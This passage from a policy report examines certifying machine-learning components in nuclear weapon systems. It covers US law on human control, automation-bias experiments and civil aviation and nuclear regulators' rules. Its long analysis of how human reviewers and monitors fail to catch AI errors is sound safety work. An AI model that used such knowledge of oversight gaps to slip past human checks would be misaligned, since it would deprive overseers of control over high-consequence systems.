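| Low stakes | Usually | No, since a bad plan could misdirect a weapon | No |
| Commercial counterpart | Yes | In part, such as route planning | Only for parts of the task, such as image recognition |
| Time for review | Yes | Yes | Minutes at most in some cases |
| Clear truth | Yes, once a technician inspects the part | For fuel and distance, but not for how enemy defences will behave | For test launches, but not for a large attack |
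| Can carry on without it | Yes, with fixed replacement dates | Yes, more slowly | Only if officers keep separate displays and the skill to use them |
| Independent remedy | Yes, through inspections | Yes, until launch or release | In part, through direct checks of the sensors |

Predictive maintenance does well on every condition, but the harm from a wrong answer depends on the part being maintained. A network's wrong estimate of when an aircraft's pump will fail can cause delays and expense, while wrong advice to postpone replacing a weapon's strong link could weaken protection against an accidental detonation. A programme office should therefore apply the conditions to each part of the weapon system separately, rather than to predictive maintenance as a whole.

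Mission planning is an intermediate case. A simple program could calculate whether a proposed route exceeds an aircraft's fuel and reject every route that does. No comparable check exists for a judgement about whether the enemy will regard a strike as limited. Planning software that meets the third condition in peacetime could also fail it in wartime, when the condition matters most and there would be less time for review.

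Attack warning does not fully meet any of Lin's six conditions. Lin advises policymakers to consider the conditions together, because they have no common scale, and regards an application as more sensible the more of them it meets. This approach is useful for comparing proposals but too permissive for certification, because a use with catastrophic stakes and no time for review could meet the other four conditions and still be a bad idea. For anything near a Critical Signal, it would be safer to require an independent remedy.

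### Human control in US law and policy

US policy supports parts of the boundary approach, but mostly concerns the order to use a weapon and what follows it. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 lists three safeguards that AI should not compromise: the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions on nuclear use. The wording appears in *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

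An advisory-only network on a bomber leaves all three safeguards formally intact. A network with a veto leaves the human actions in place but could stop the weapon from working. A network that judged whether a launch message was genuine would bear directly on the second safeguard. The third covers the execution of a decision, not the information that led to it. In the same section, Congress describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of early-warning networks but asks for particular care.

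The Department of Defense had gone further in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Lin quotes, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI would stay subordinate to human authority and accountability. Shanahan (2025) quotes the testimony in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Keeping AI subordinate makes a person responsible for each decision, but faster decisions leave that person less time to find out whether the machine is wrong.

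In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster and ensure that fielded systems are robust, steerable and controllable. New Kerala's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026) reports that it also orders a new directive on autonomy in weapon systems within 90 days and rescinds the Biden administration's policy. The promise about informing the President came from a separate document, the posture review, so the memorandum does not obviously cancel it.

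Congress was considering firmer limits in the same month. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require military AI systems to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. It would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could eventually show how often boundaries catch errors. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that the systems work against enemies who adapt, although the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

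The draft was not yet law in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the version the full House had passed.

Small differences in legal wording would matter for the camera network. The committee's draft bans AI from the decision to launch, which the network never makes, so all three designs would probably remain legal. A March 2026 bill (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026) would instead ban AI in the "execution" of a launch or detonation. That might rule out the monitored design, because the network's position estimate helps determine whether and where the crew release the bomb.

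Neither ban would clearly cover a network that reports an incoming attack. Bill text from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) comes closer because it places any use of AI relating to NC3 in a "high-consequence" category. Senator Gillibrand also proposed a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, but the Arms Control Association reports that the committee left it out. A targeting ban could cover the mission-planning software that the Air Force exempts from certification.

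### Advice that never touches a Critical Signal

An attack-warning network that reports to officers and has no connection to any weapon can exactly meet the definition of an advisory-only function. A reviewer could quickly certify that separation, but a false report from the network would be just as dangerous.

The boundary around the camera network works better because two systems outside it limit the harm. The inertial system measures the aircraft's motion independently, and the conventional check uses its own data. A President who receives a warning may have no independent source to check it against. Lin imagines a chain of command in which machines do everything from processing the satellite data to making a confident recommendation. A human remains in the loop but knows only what the machines report. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking,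 makes this worse.

AI can also influence nuclear decisions from well outside the warning system. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, says that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that a huge number of conventional sensors and networks feed or could feed into them. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports about an enemy's troop movements, and that summary might shape a briefing on nuclear options. The people at the briefing may not know that AI was involved. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, but he considered indirect use almost certain. His judgement about direct use depends on where NC3 begins, since tools such as Pathfinder already combine warning data.

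AI could raise the risk without advising anyone about nuclear weapons. In another of Lin's scenarios, a country lets an AI attack satellites during a conventional war. If the satellites also support the other side's nuclear forces, that side may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming. An analysis of Critical Signals would not cover this risk, because the AI is in a different weapon system and the other country makes the dangerous decision.

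Some of the remedies are procedural. Shanahan wants US leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. Officers would then at least know which conclusions to check against another source. They would also need access to that source, such as the separate satellite and radar readings, and enough practice to interpret the readings without the network.

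The time available for a decision may matter more than any of these limits on the component, and it depends partly on the weapons themselves. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable to a first strike, which creates pressure to launch them on warning, before the attack arrives. Lin points out that a country without such missiles would have less reason to act on an unconfirmed report, though he takes no position on whether the United States should give them up. Assessors therefore cannot judge the risk from a warning network by its software alone.

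The formula for monitors also applies to officers who review a warning. In this case, c is the share of false reports that their other information would expose, and m is the chance that they accept such a report anyway. If officers see only the network's output, c is 0 and they accept every false report. Suppose that separate displays would expose 9 false reports in 10, and that officers under pressure overlook the evidence in 1 case out of 5. They would then accept 28 per cent of false reports (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2). Both figures are invented. Reviewing the code could not supply real ones, so the programme office would have to run experiments in which trained officers receive some reports that the testers know to be false.

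## Experiments on people who check machine advice

An advisory-only design depends on people noticing when the advice is wrong, and psychologists have been measuring how often they do since the 1990s. The experiments closest to nuclear work come from Sandia. *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) reports on a project about international nuclear safeguards, the checks that countries use civil nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. Safeguards analysts search large numbers of photographs and satellite images, and a neural network could mark what they are looking for. The project examined how the network's errors affect analysts' own judgement.

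### Sandia's search tasks

Most of the participants looked for a letter T among similar shapes, a standard laboratory task that needs no expertise. The researchers recruited participants online and showed each one 120 cloudy grey images of ten shapes each, 72 of which contained a true T. In most of the experiments, a blue box marked the shape that a network had supposedly picked out. The network was simulated, so the researchers could set its accuracy exactly. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results.

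Without boxes, 37 people judged 80 per cent of the images correctly. With boxes, another 208 people judged 87 per cent correctly when the network was right half the time, and 97 per cent when it was right 95 per cent of the time. Even a poor network helped overall. The results for the network's errors were less encouraging:

| Accuracy of the simulated network | False marks that people rejected | Unmarked Ts that people found |
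|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 94 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 97 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 89 per cent | 52 per cent |

A person can reject a false mark by looking inside the box, but they have to search the whole image to find an unmarked T, and people seem to search less carefully when the network is usually right. People working alone found 74 per cent of the Ts. The aided group did worse on the images where the network had missed a T, which is where they were most needed. The aided workers also had better records than those working alone, so the real loss may be larger.

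As a result, improving the network helps less than one would expect from its accuracy. The 70 per cent network left 12 images with an unmarked T and no box at all, and people overlooked the T in about 4 of them. The 90 per cent network left 4 such images, and people overlooked the T in about 2. The network's misses fell by two thirds, but the number that people also missed fell by only about half.

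Expertise helped in a more realistic version. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues describe how people searched real photographs for cooling towers with help from a simulated network that was right 80 per cent of the time. Novices did worse with wrong advice than with none. A small group of Sandia's nuclear fuel-cycle experts did no worse, and still benefited from correct advice. Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting such networks to produce more false marks and fewer misses, because people catch false marks more easily than misses. That suits safeguards but would be risky for attack warning, where a false mark is a report of missiles that do not exist.

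In another Sandia study, *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023), 14 trained reviewers judged whether short excerpts about a weapon system contained classified information. When a machine-learning tool wrongly suggested "unclassified" and listed the terms behind its suggestion, the reviewers' accuracy on classified excerpts was 25 per cent lower than without advice. Wrong suggestions from a rule-based tool, which gave no explanation, caused no significant fall. In a follow-up with seven reviewers and full-length documents, wrong suggestions had no clear effect on accuracy, but reviewers were more confident when they accepted a wrong "unclassified" than when they correctly rejected it. A certifier therefore could not use a reviewer's confidence as evidence that the reviewer had checked the suggestion.

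### Students, pilots, cadets and doctors

Much of this research goes back to an experiment that Linda Skitka and two colleagues published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew a simple flight simulator, half of them with a monitoring aid that prompted them to respond to events. The researchers told the aided group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. On six occasions the aid gave no prompt when it should have. The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for the unaided students. On six other occasions the aid prompted an action that the gauges contradicted, and the aided students followed the prompt an average of 3.92 times, or 65 per cent.

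The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81 per cent when it was 94 per cent. They did better overall than the unaided group, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. A designer who looked only at the total would conclude that the aid had made the students safer.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots in one simulator test shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they could have checked five other indicators. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

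In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a national security task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Across all conditions, they changed it 23 per cent of the time. When the advice was presented as coming from the algorithm, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since some of the suggestions were right.

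In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier images, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may partly explain the gap, but they did not test this, and the two surveys were three years apart.

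The cadets' result is encouraging, but the 8.3 per cent includes only those who switched to the machine's wrong answer. It omits cadets whose first answer was already the same wrong one, so it understates the share of machine errors that got past them. The cadets got 23 per cent of their practice rounds wrong. If their first answers were wrong as often in the experiment, nearly a third of the machine's errors would have gone uncorrected.

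Results from studies of doctors vary widely. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI ratings. When the AI rating was wrong, the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with pathologists in which accuracy got worse with AI help in only 0.6 per cent of observations.

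These figures conflict less than they appear to, because the pathologists' rate covers all observations, including the many in which the AI was right, while the radiologists' figures cover cases where it was wrong. If a network rarely errs, a rate measured over all observations will be low even if users accept every error. For certification, the useful figure is the share of the machine's errors that people catch.

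### What a reviewer adds to the failure rate

Suppose that a component gives a wrong output once in 1,000 uses and that a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors:

```
1/1,000 × (1 − 0.80) = 1/5,000
```

If a reviewer is equally likely to catch any of the machine's errors, and catches 80 per cent of them, only a fifth of the errors get through. But the evidence that misled the machine might also mislead the reviewer, as when both see the same simulated attack on the same screen. If this happens in half of the cases, and the reviewer catches none of those errors but 80 per cent of the rest, the overall catch rate is 40 per cent. If time is also short and the reviewer catches only half of the rest, the rate falls to 25 per cent.

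| Situation (figures invented) | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence and enough time | 80 per cent | 1 in 5,000 |
| Same evidence misleads both in half the cases | 40 per cent | 1 in 1,700 |
| Same evidence, and little time | 25 per cent | 1 in 1,300 |

In the last row, the reviewer adds almost nothing. The rates measured in experiments are not much better. Skitka's students resisted 35 per cent of the false prompts, a rate that would let through an error in 1 of every 1,500 cases. Sandia's participants found 52 per cent of the Ts that the 90 per cent network left unmarked, which would let through an error in 1 of every 2,100.

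The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice, with a time limit on half of the images. In about 7 per cent of the aided judgements, wrong advice overturned an estimate that the expert had got right alone. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the experts rely more on the AI, and their errors were larger.

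The calculation also omits the harm a reviewer can do by rejecting good advice. In 1,000 uses, the component is right 999 times. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 1 per cent of those correct outputs adds about 10 errors and, on average, catches less than one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test should measure both whether people catch errors and whether they accept correct output. This matters most in attack warning, where rejecting a true report could be disastrous.

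### Remedies and their measured effects

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias made them follow fewer false prompts, but they missed just as many events when the aid gave no prompt. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone on either kind of error. Nuclear operations rely on a second person to stop one individual from acting without authority. A second person is a good defence against that, but this result suggests a weak one against a display that misleads both people.

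Instructions can help a little. Matzen and colleagues told some participants to watch for the network's errors in general and others simply to do their best. Averaged over the three accuracy levels, the first group rejected 59 per cent of false marks, compared with 43 per cent for the second, and found 37 per cent of unmarked Ts, compared with 26 per cent. Participants warned specifically about unmarked Ts found only 31 per cent of them. Those told that the images without a T mattered most found 42 per cent, apparently because they searched the unmarked images properly.

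Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that holding professional pilots accountable for their results did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but an organisation can't easily create that feeling by ordering it.

Telling people how far to trust a machine affects them whether or not the machine is right. The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. It would be if tested systems were more accurate, but in the experiment the researchers assigned right and wrong suggestions at random under both descriptions. A surety certificate would be a very strong statement of the same kind, so certifying an advisory component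 could make its users check it less.

Explanations can also help or hurt, as the document reviewers showed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task unaided. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

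The most promising remedy is probably to have people commit to a judgement before they see the advice. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this also reduces over-reliance. The aircraft experiments always used this order, which may partly explain the cadets' low rate of switching, but they had no comparison group to show how much it helped. In a warning centre, one officer could assess the raw satellite and radar data before seeing the network's conclusion, though this takes time.

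### From the laboratory to a nuclear crisis

None of these experiments closely resembles a decision about nuclear use. Sandia's online participants earned two dollars each for judging 120 images, and even the best simulated network was wrong on 1 image in 20. An officer might see one serious false warning in a career. People catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, so the laboratory results may well overstate how often an officer would catch one.

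High stakes could reduce over-reliance on machine advice. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become more cautious about algorithms as a decision becomes more serious. But caution can also lead people to reject correct advice, with fatal results. In 1988 the combat system of the cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and shot the airliner down, as Kahn and colleagues recount. In 2003 over-reliance on automation contributed to two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles, which killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an error in an automated identification aid and partly to a practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

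Shanahan expects automation bias to be worst under the time pressure, ambiguity and stress of a crisis. He calls exercises "crucial, yet insufficient", because no simulation captures all of NC3 in a real crisis. Exercises are still much closer to the real task than searching for a T, and they could use the officers who would be on duty.

### Certifying the person and the machine as one unit

Supporters of learned components can fairly reply that people who review conventional systems also make mistakes. Sandia's unaided participants missed a quarter of the Ts. Wrong advice from a colleague can also mislead reviewers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites a study in which inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person.

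Under this reply, the aided officer should be compared with the same officer using the existing system, not with a perfect one. Even by that comparison, an aid can improve average performance while making the rare, dangerous error more likely to take effect. Warning officers also still differ from code reviewers, who work before the software enters service, have no countdown, and can return to a doubtful line the next day.

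A certifier could require a measured error-detection rate for the human and machine together. Certification would apply to a particular version of the network together with its display, its procedure and officers trained to a stated standard. Testers would plant known errors among correct outputs and record which errors the officers catch and which correct outputs they reject. The tests would include cases in which the officer's other evidence is also misleading. They would also include officers who are tired or under pressure, as the Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes.

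Testers can support a modest claim about the catch rate with few planted errors. If officers catch all 14 planted errors, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the catch rate is above 80 per cent, because 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04. A test plan that allows for one miss needs 22 errors. The planted errors must also be as rare as errors in service, or the officers will be unusually alert. If one report in 1,000 contains an error and each report takes 30 seconds to check, 14 officers could complete the 14-error test in a little over eight hours by checking 1,000 reports each.

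If a component errs once in 1,000 uses, officers would have to catch 99.9 per cent of its errors to reduce undetected errors to one in a million uses. None of these experiments found people performing anywhere near that level. Demonstrating it would take about 3,000 planted errors, hidden among 3 million reports, without a miss.

Testers would also have to keep the planted errors away from the live warning system, to avoid another false alarm like the one in November 1979. They would have to measure the detection rate again whenever engineers retrained the network.

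## Certification of machine learning in aviation and civil nuclear power

Regulators of airliners and nuclear power stations have a problem similar to that of the people who certify weapons, because they are responsible for software whose failure could kill many people, and engineers now want to put neural networks in it. Unlike the weapons laboratories, these regulators have begun to state publicly which learned components they might accept, for which functions and on what evidence.

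### How critical a function may be

Civil aviation engineers grade each function by the worst effect its failure could have. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, for example by causing the loss of the aircraft. Level C is for functions whose failure could have major effects, meaning that it reduces safety margins or adds significantly to the crew's workload, and level E is for functions whose failure has no effect on safety. Developers must supply more evidence when the possible effects are more severe.

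Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have had a joint committee on AI in aviation since 2019. The committee is writing a standard for learned components in aircraft and air traffic control. It presented a draft to a meeting of the US regulator in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), with three limits on the first edition:

- Training must end before the network enters service.
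- The network must have learned from examples labelled with the right answer.
- The function may be no more critical than level C. If the hazard assessment gives level A or B, developers cannot use the standard.

The committee describes the last limit as a guard against "novelty uncertainties". Unlike most of the criteria proposed for nuclear weapons, it is one that a component can clearly fail.

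The first ballot on the draft standard drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee has missed its target of publishing in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, also classifies AI by how much it leaves to people. EASA (2026) set out four levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators. The paper does not discuss weapons, so the last column below adds rough counterparts:

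| Level | What the AI does | Rough counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorting sensor records for later study |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information or decide | A camera network that only advises a bomber crew |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A camera network that feeds the aircraft's navigation |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | A fire alarm that starts the sprinklers itself |

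These levels do not measure how dangerous a mistake would be. Level 1 would include both a program that suggests a maintenance date and a network that reports a missile attack to officers. EASA therefore wants the amount of evidence to depend on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the output.

Most of EASA's detailed texts are still guidance or proposals. It published guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in March 2024 and proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a further draft of its guidance that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. EASA's conference paper lists uses that industry is exploring, such as assistance to aircrew and air traffic controllers, but does not name any component that EASA has approved.

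The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly states on its *Technical Discipline* page that the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report published by the FAA, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

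### The operating domain and its data

A regulator can ask the developer to state where a network is supposed to work, even if nobody can read what it does. Developers usually do this with an operational design domain, a written description of the inputs and conditions the component was designed for. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) explains that engineers can describe a domain by its parameters, the variables that characterise the inputs. The developer then has to show that the data are representative, relevant, complete and accurate for that domain.

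For the fire alarm network, the parameters could be the temperature, from −40 to 160 degrees, and its change over the past minute, from −100 to 100 degrees. Engineers could divide each range into ten steps of 20 degrees, which makes 100 cells, and require training records in every cell. Twenty-five of the cells cover vaults that are hotter than 60 degrees and cooling. No training records fall in those cells, so an auditor would see the gap before anyone trained the network, even if the auditor had not thought of sprinklers.

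Some cells would be empty for good reason. For example, a vault at −40 degrees can't have been 100 degrees colder a minute earlier. The developer would have to justify each empty cell, which is manageable for 100 cells. But if engineers described camera images by ten parameters, such as snow depth, smoke and the angle of the sun, with five steps for each, the grid would have nearly 10 million cells (5¹⁰). The grid also cannot reveal a gap in a parameter that nobody listed.

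*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of small networks that estimate an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from simulated camera images. A network trained only on afternoon images had an average error score of 3.3 in the afternoon and 68.9 at night. Another, trained on morning, afternoon, night and overcast images, scored 3.7 in the afternoon and 15.7 at night. The broader training data greatly reduced the error at night, but it was still about four times the afternoon error. Training a network on data from every part of its operating domain therefore does not ensure that it performs equally well throughout.

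### Tracing the steps of learning

In ordinary aircraft software, engineers can trace source code to the functions it serves. The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE acknowledges that engineers cannot do this directly for the low-level design that training produces. Regulators instead want developers to document the steps that led to the model's weights.

Agogino and colleagues list evidence for each step: the requirements, the data, the choice of algorithm and network, the training, the conversion into a program for the aircraft's computer, and the installation in the larger system. Developers would check the network's performance during development, at the end of development, and after the conversion. The last check matters because the converted program may do its arithmetic differently from the trained network.

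Records like these would be useful to the Air Force Safety Center because they could show who chose the data, whether anyone changed them, and which version of the network passed which test. But they would not satisfy the traceability rule in DAFMAN 91-119, because they would show where the weights came from but not what each weight does. Agogino and colleagues also do not say how much evidence is enough for a function of a given criticality.

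Paul and colleagues also want developers and certifiers to use separate data and not share them, because a developer who knows the certifier's data may tune the network to do well on them, leaving it to perform badly on other data. Air Force verifiers already keep their tests secret from developers for a similar reason. For a network, they would also have to collect their own labelled examples and keep them secret.

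### The Air Force's own advice on neural networks

The US Air Force has addressed neural networks in its airworthiness rules, which are separate from its nuclear rules. On 26 October 2022, its airworthiness office issued an advisory, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality*, which applies to all aircraft the service owns or operates. The Air Force uses "complex functions" to mean software, such as neural networks, that relies on "adaptive and learning algorithms" instead of programmed behaviour.

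The advisory warns that such designs typically do not meet all the Air Force's verification expectations for safety-critical software, and that ordinary testing and analysis may not be enough. A programme office that wants to use one may need a special system architecture and tailored standards. The advisory recommends that the office consult Air Force experts early.

This is the closest public counterpart to the nuclear criteria from the same service, but it contains no test or error rate. In practice it resembles the deviation process in nuclear certification, because each programme negotiates its own evidence. The Air Force also groups neural networks with "similar non-deterministic algorithms", although a frozen network on fixed hardware can be deterministic.

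### Building an assurance case

Because an assurance case attaches evidence to each reason for its top claim, a reviewer can attack any single step. Paul and colleagues organise theirs around three properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for certifying software that existing standards do not fit:

- Intent means that the requirements correctly and completely describe what people want.
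- Correctness means that the product meets those requirements in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity means that anything in the product that the requirements did not call for has no unacceptable effect.

The fire alarm is small enough for a complete example. Suppose that engineers have added the line of ordinary code that sounds the alarm above 60 degrees whatever the network does, and that the alarm calls people to the vault. The top claim is that the alarm will sound in every vault fire:

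| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that a reviewer should raise |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: every fire heats the vault above 60 degrees or warms it by more than 10 degrees in a minute | A review by fire engineers and records of past fires | A smouldering fire may do neither |
| Operating domain: the sensor reports true readings, in whole degrees and within the stated ranges | The sensor's specification and regular inspections | A broken sensor may report a steady 20 degrees |
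| Correctness: the alarm sounds at every reading where the written rule requires it | A test of all 40,401 possible readings, with no missed alarm | The test may have run on a different processor |
| Innocuity: extra alarms do no harm | The same test, which finds 90 readings that set off the alarm without meeting the rule | People may start to ignore the alarm |

The same test finds 2,764 missed alarms if the added line is removed, and the case then fails at the third claim. When the line is included, the reviewer can accept that claim without understanding the model's weights. The remaining doubts concern fires, sensors and people, which engineers know how to investigate.

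Developers cannot test a network that recognises terrain this completely. They would have to support the correctness claim with samples, proofs of limited properties and training records. An assurance case would show how much of the claim each of these supports, but it cannot make weak evidence stronger.

### A network at the highest level

Paul and colleagues, who work for General Electric companies, tried the method on a much harder component. They wrote their report for the FAA, but it is not FAA policy. Their hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a network, and the flight management system uses the three estimates to steer. Because a failure could be catastrophic, they assign the system to level A, which is above the limit in the draft standard.

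Innocuity is the property closest to the Air Force's requirement that software perform its authorised functions "and nothing else", and it gave them the most trouble. They could not divide the network into parts and show that each part was either required or harmless. In their argument, engineers instead list every way the component's behaviour could contribute to an unacceptable effect. A requirement on the component, or on a system that receives its output, must then address each item.

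This is considerably weaker than code review, because a list of failures contains only those its writers foresaw. Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is hard to prove such a list complete.

To catch wrong estimates, Paul and colleagues require the flight management system to announce a failure when all three networks' estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. But if the networks learned from the same images, they could make the same mistake on a dark runway, and the system would not announce a failure because their estimates agreed. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs that students had written separately failed together in much the same way. Paul and colleagues call the redundancy a simple illustration, and a real design would presumably compare the networks with a different kind of sensor.

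### What nuclear regulators have concluded

Nuclear regulators have been more doubtful about trusting the component itself. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out shared principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The principles are not formal guidance, and the regulators noted that the industry had limited experience of AI in safety and security applications.

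They sort uses by how serious a failure would be and how autonomous the AI is. If a failure could be serious but people have time to check the output, as with a tool that helps design a safety system, a robust check may be enough. If people don't have time, as with an algorithm that helps control or protect a reactor, either the AI must work properly or more robust systems must deal with its failure. In nuclear weapon systems, peacetime mission planning resembles the first case and attack warning resembles the second.

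The regulators write that nobody can yet quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. They conclude that confidence may have to come from the surrounding architecture, such as conventional systems that restrict the AI's outputs to a safe range. They also advise using the simplest suitable technology, which may mean not using AI.

The statement about failure probability is too strong if taken literally, because a run of 3,000 correct answers does put an upper limit on a network's failure probability if the inputs represent real use. The regulators more plausibly mean that nobody can yet show that the inputs are representative enough to justify such a limit for a working plant. They add that for most AI systems, testing alone cannot give any significant assurance of safety.

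Two later reports do not overturn the finding. In March 2026 the consultancy Adelard completed *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* for the British regulator. It judged that an AI component cannot currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software, and that the obstacles are "effectively insurmountable" with present technology for all but the simplest applications. In July 2026 Paul and colleagues still listed as an open question how to quantify a network's failure probability the way engineers do for ordinary sensors.

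Adelard explains the difficulty in terms of the two kinds of evidence that British regulators expect for any computer-based system: proof that the developers followed excellent practice at every stage, and a thorough independent assessment of the finished product. In conventional software, good practice prevents faults or catches them at the next stage. Developers of a network have little settled practice to follow, and it would not remove faults in the same way, because nobody can trace a wrong answer to a mistake in the design. Independent assessors can often do little more than test the network from outside.

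Adelard does not conclude that Britain should keep AI out of nuclear plants. British law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so a network that sometimes fails may be justified if it removes a greater danger. The three regulators give the example of a robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed box. The robot might damage the box, but using it is worthwhile if that risk is negligible compared with the radiation dose it spares workers.

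### How far the civil rules fit nuclear weapons

That kind of exchange is possible for some parts of a weapon system but not others. A network that detects vault fires earlier than existing alarms would reduce one surety risk while adding another, and officials could compare the two. A network that helps a bomber find its target in snow mainly makes the weapon more likely to work. The Department of Defense's surety standards do not provide for accepting a higher chance of unauthorised or accidental use in return for that improvement.

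Civil regulators also rely on experience in service. Suppose that 1,000 airliners carry the same component and each flies 3,000 hours a year (all fleet figures here are invented). One year without a failure would support, at 95 per cent confidence, an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in a million hours. A fleet of 20 bombers, each flying 400 hours a year, would need 375 years without a failure to provide the same evidence. The bombers' hours would also include no wartime releases of nuclear weapons, so they would provide little evidence about the component's most important use.

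Operating experience also helps engineers correct a network. EASA and the nuclear regulators both want operators to watch for declining performance after a network enters service. A network in a weapon might stay switched off for years, with no performance to monitor, and its first serious error could leave no opportunity for repair. By contrast, the aviation industry can learn from failures under a standard capped at level C because those failures are unlikely to destroy an aircraft.

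Another advantage of reactors is that operators can shut them down. If a network's output is in doubt, a conventional system can override it and stop the reaction. A weapon that does nothing is normally safe too, so designers could make a target-confirmation network err towards refusal, as Adelard suggests for a face-recognition lock. But a refusal is a failure when the President has ordered the weapon's use. Aircraft are a closer comparison here, since pilots can't switch everything off in mid-air.

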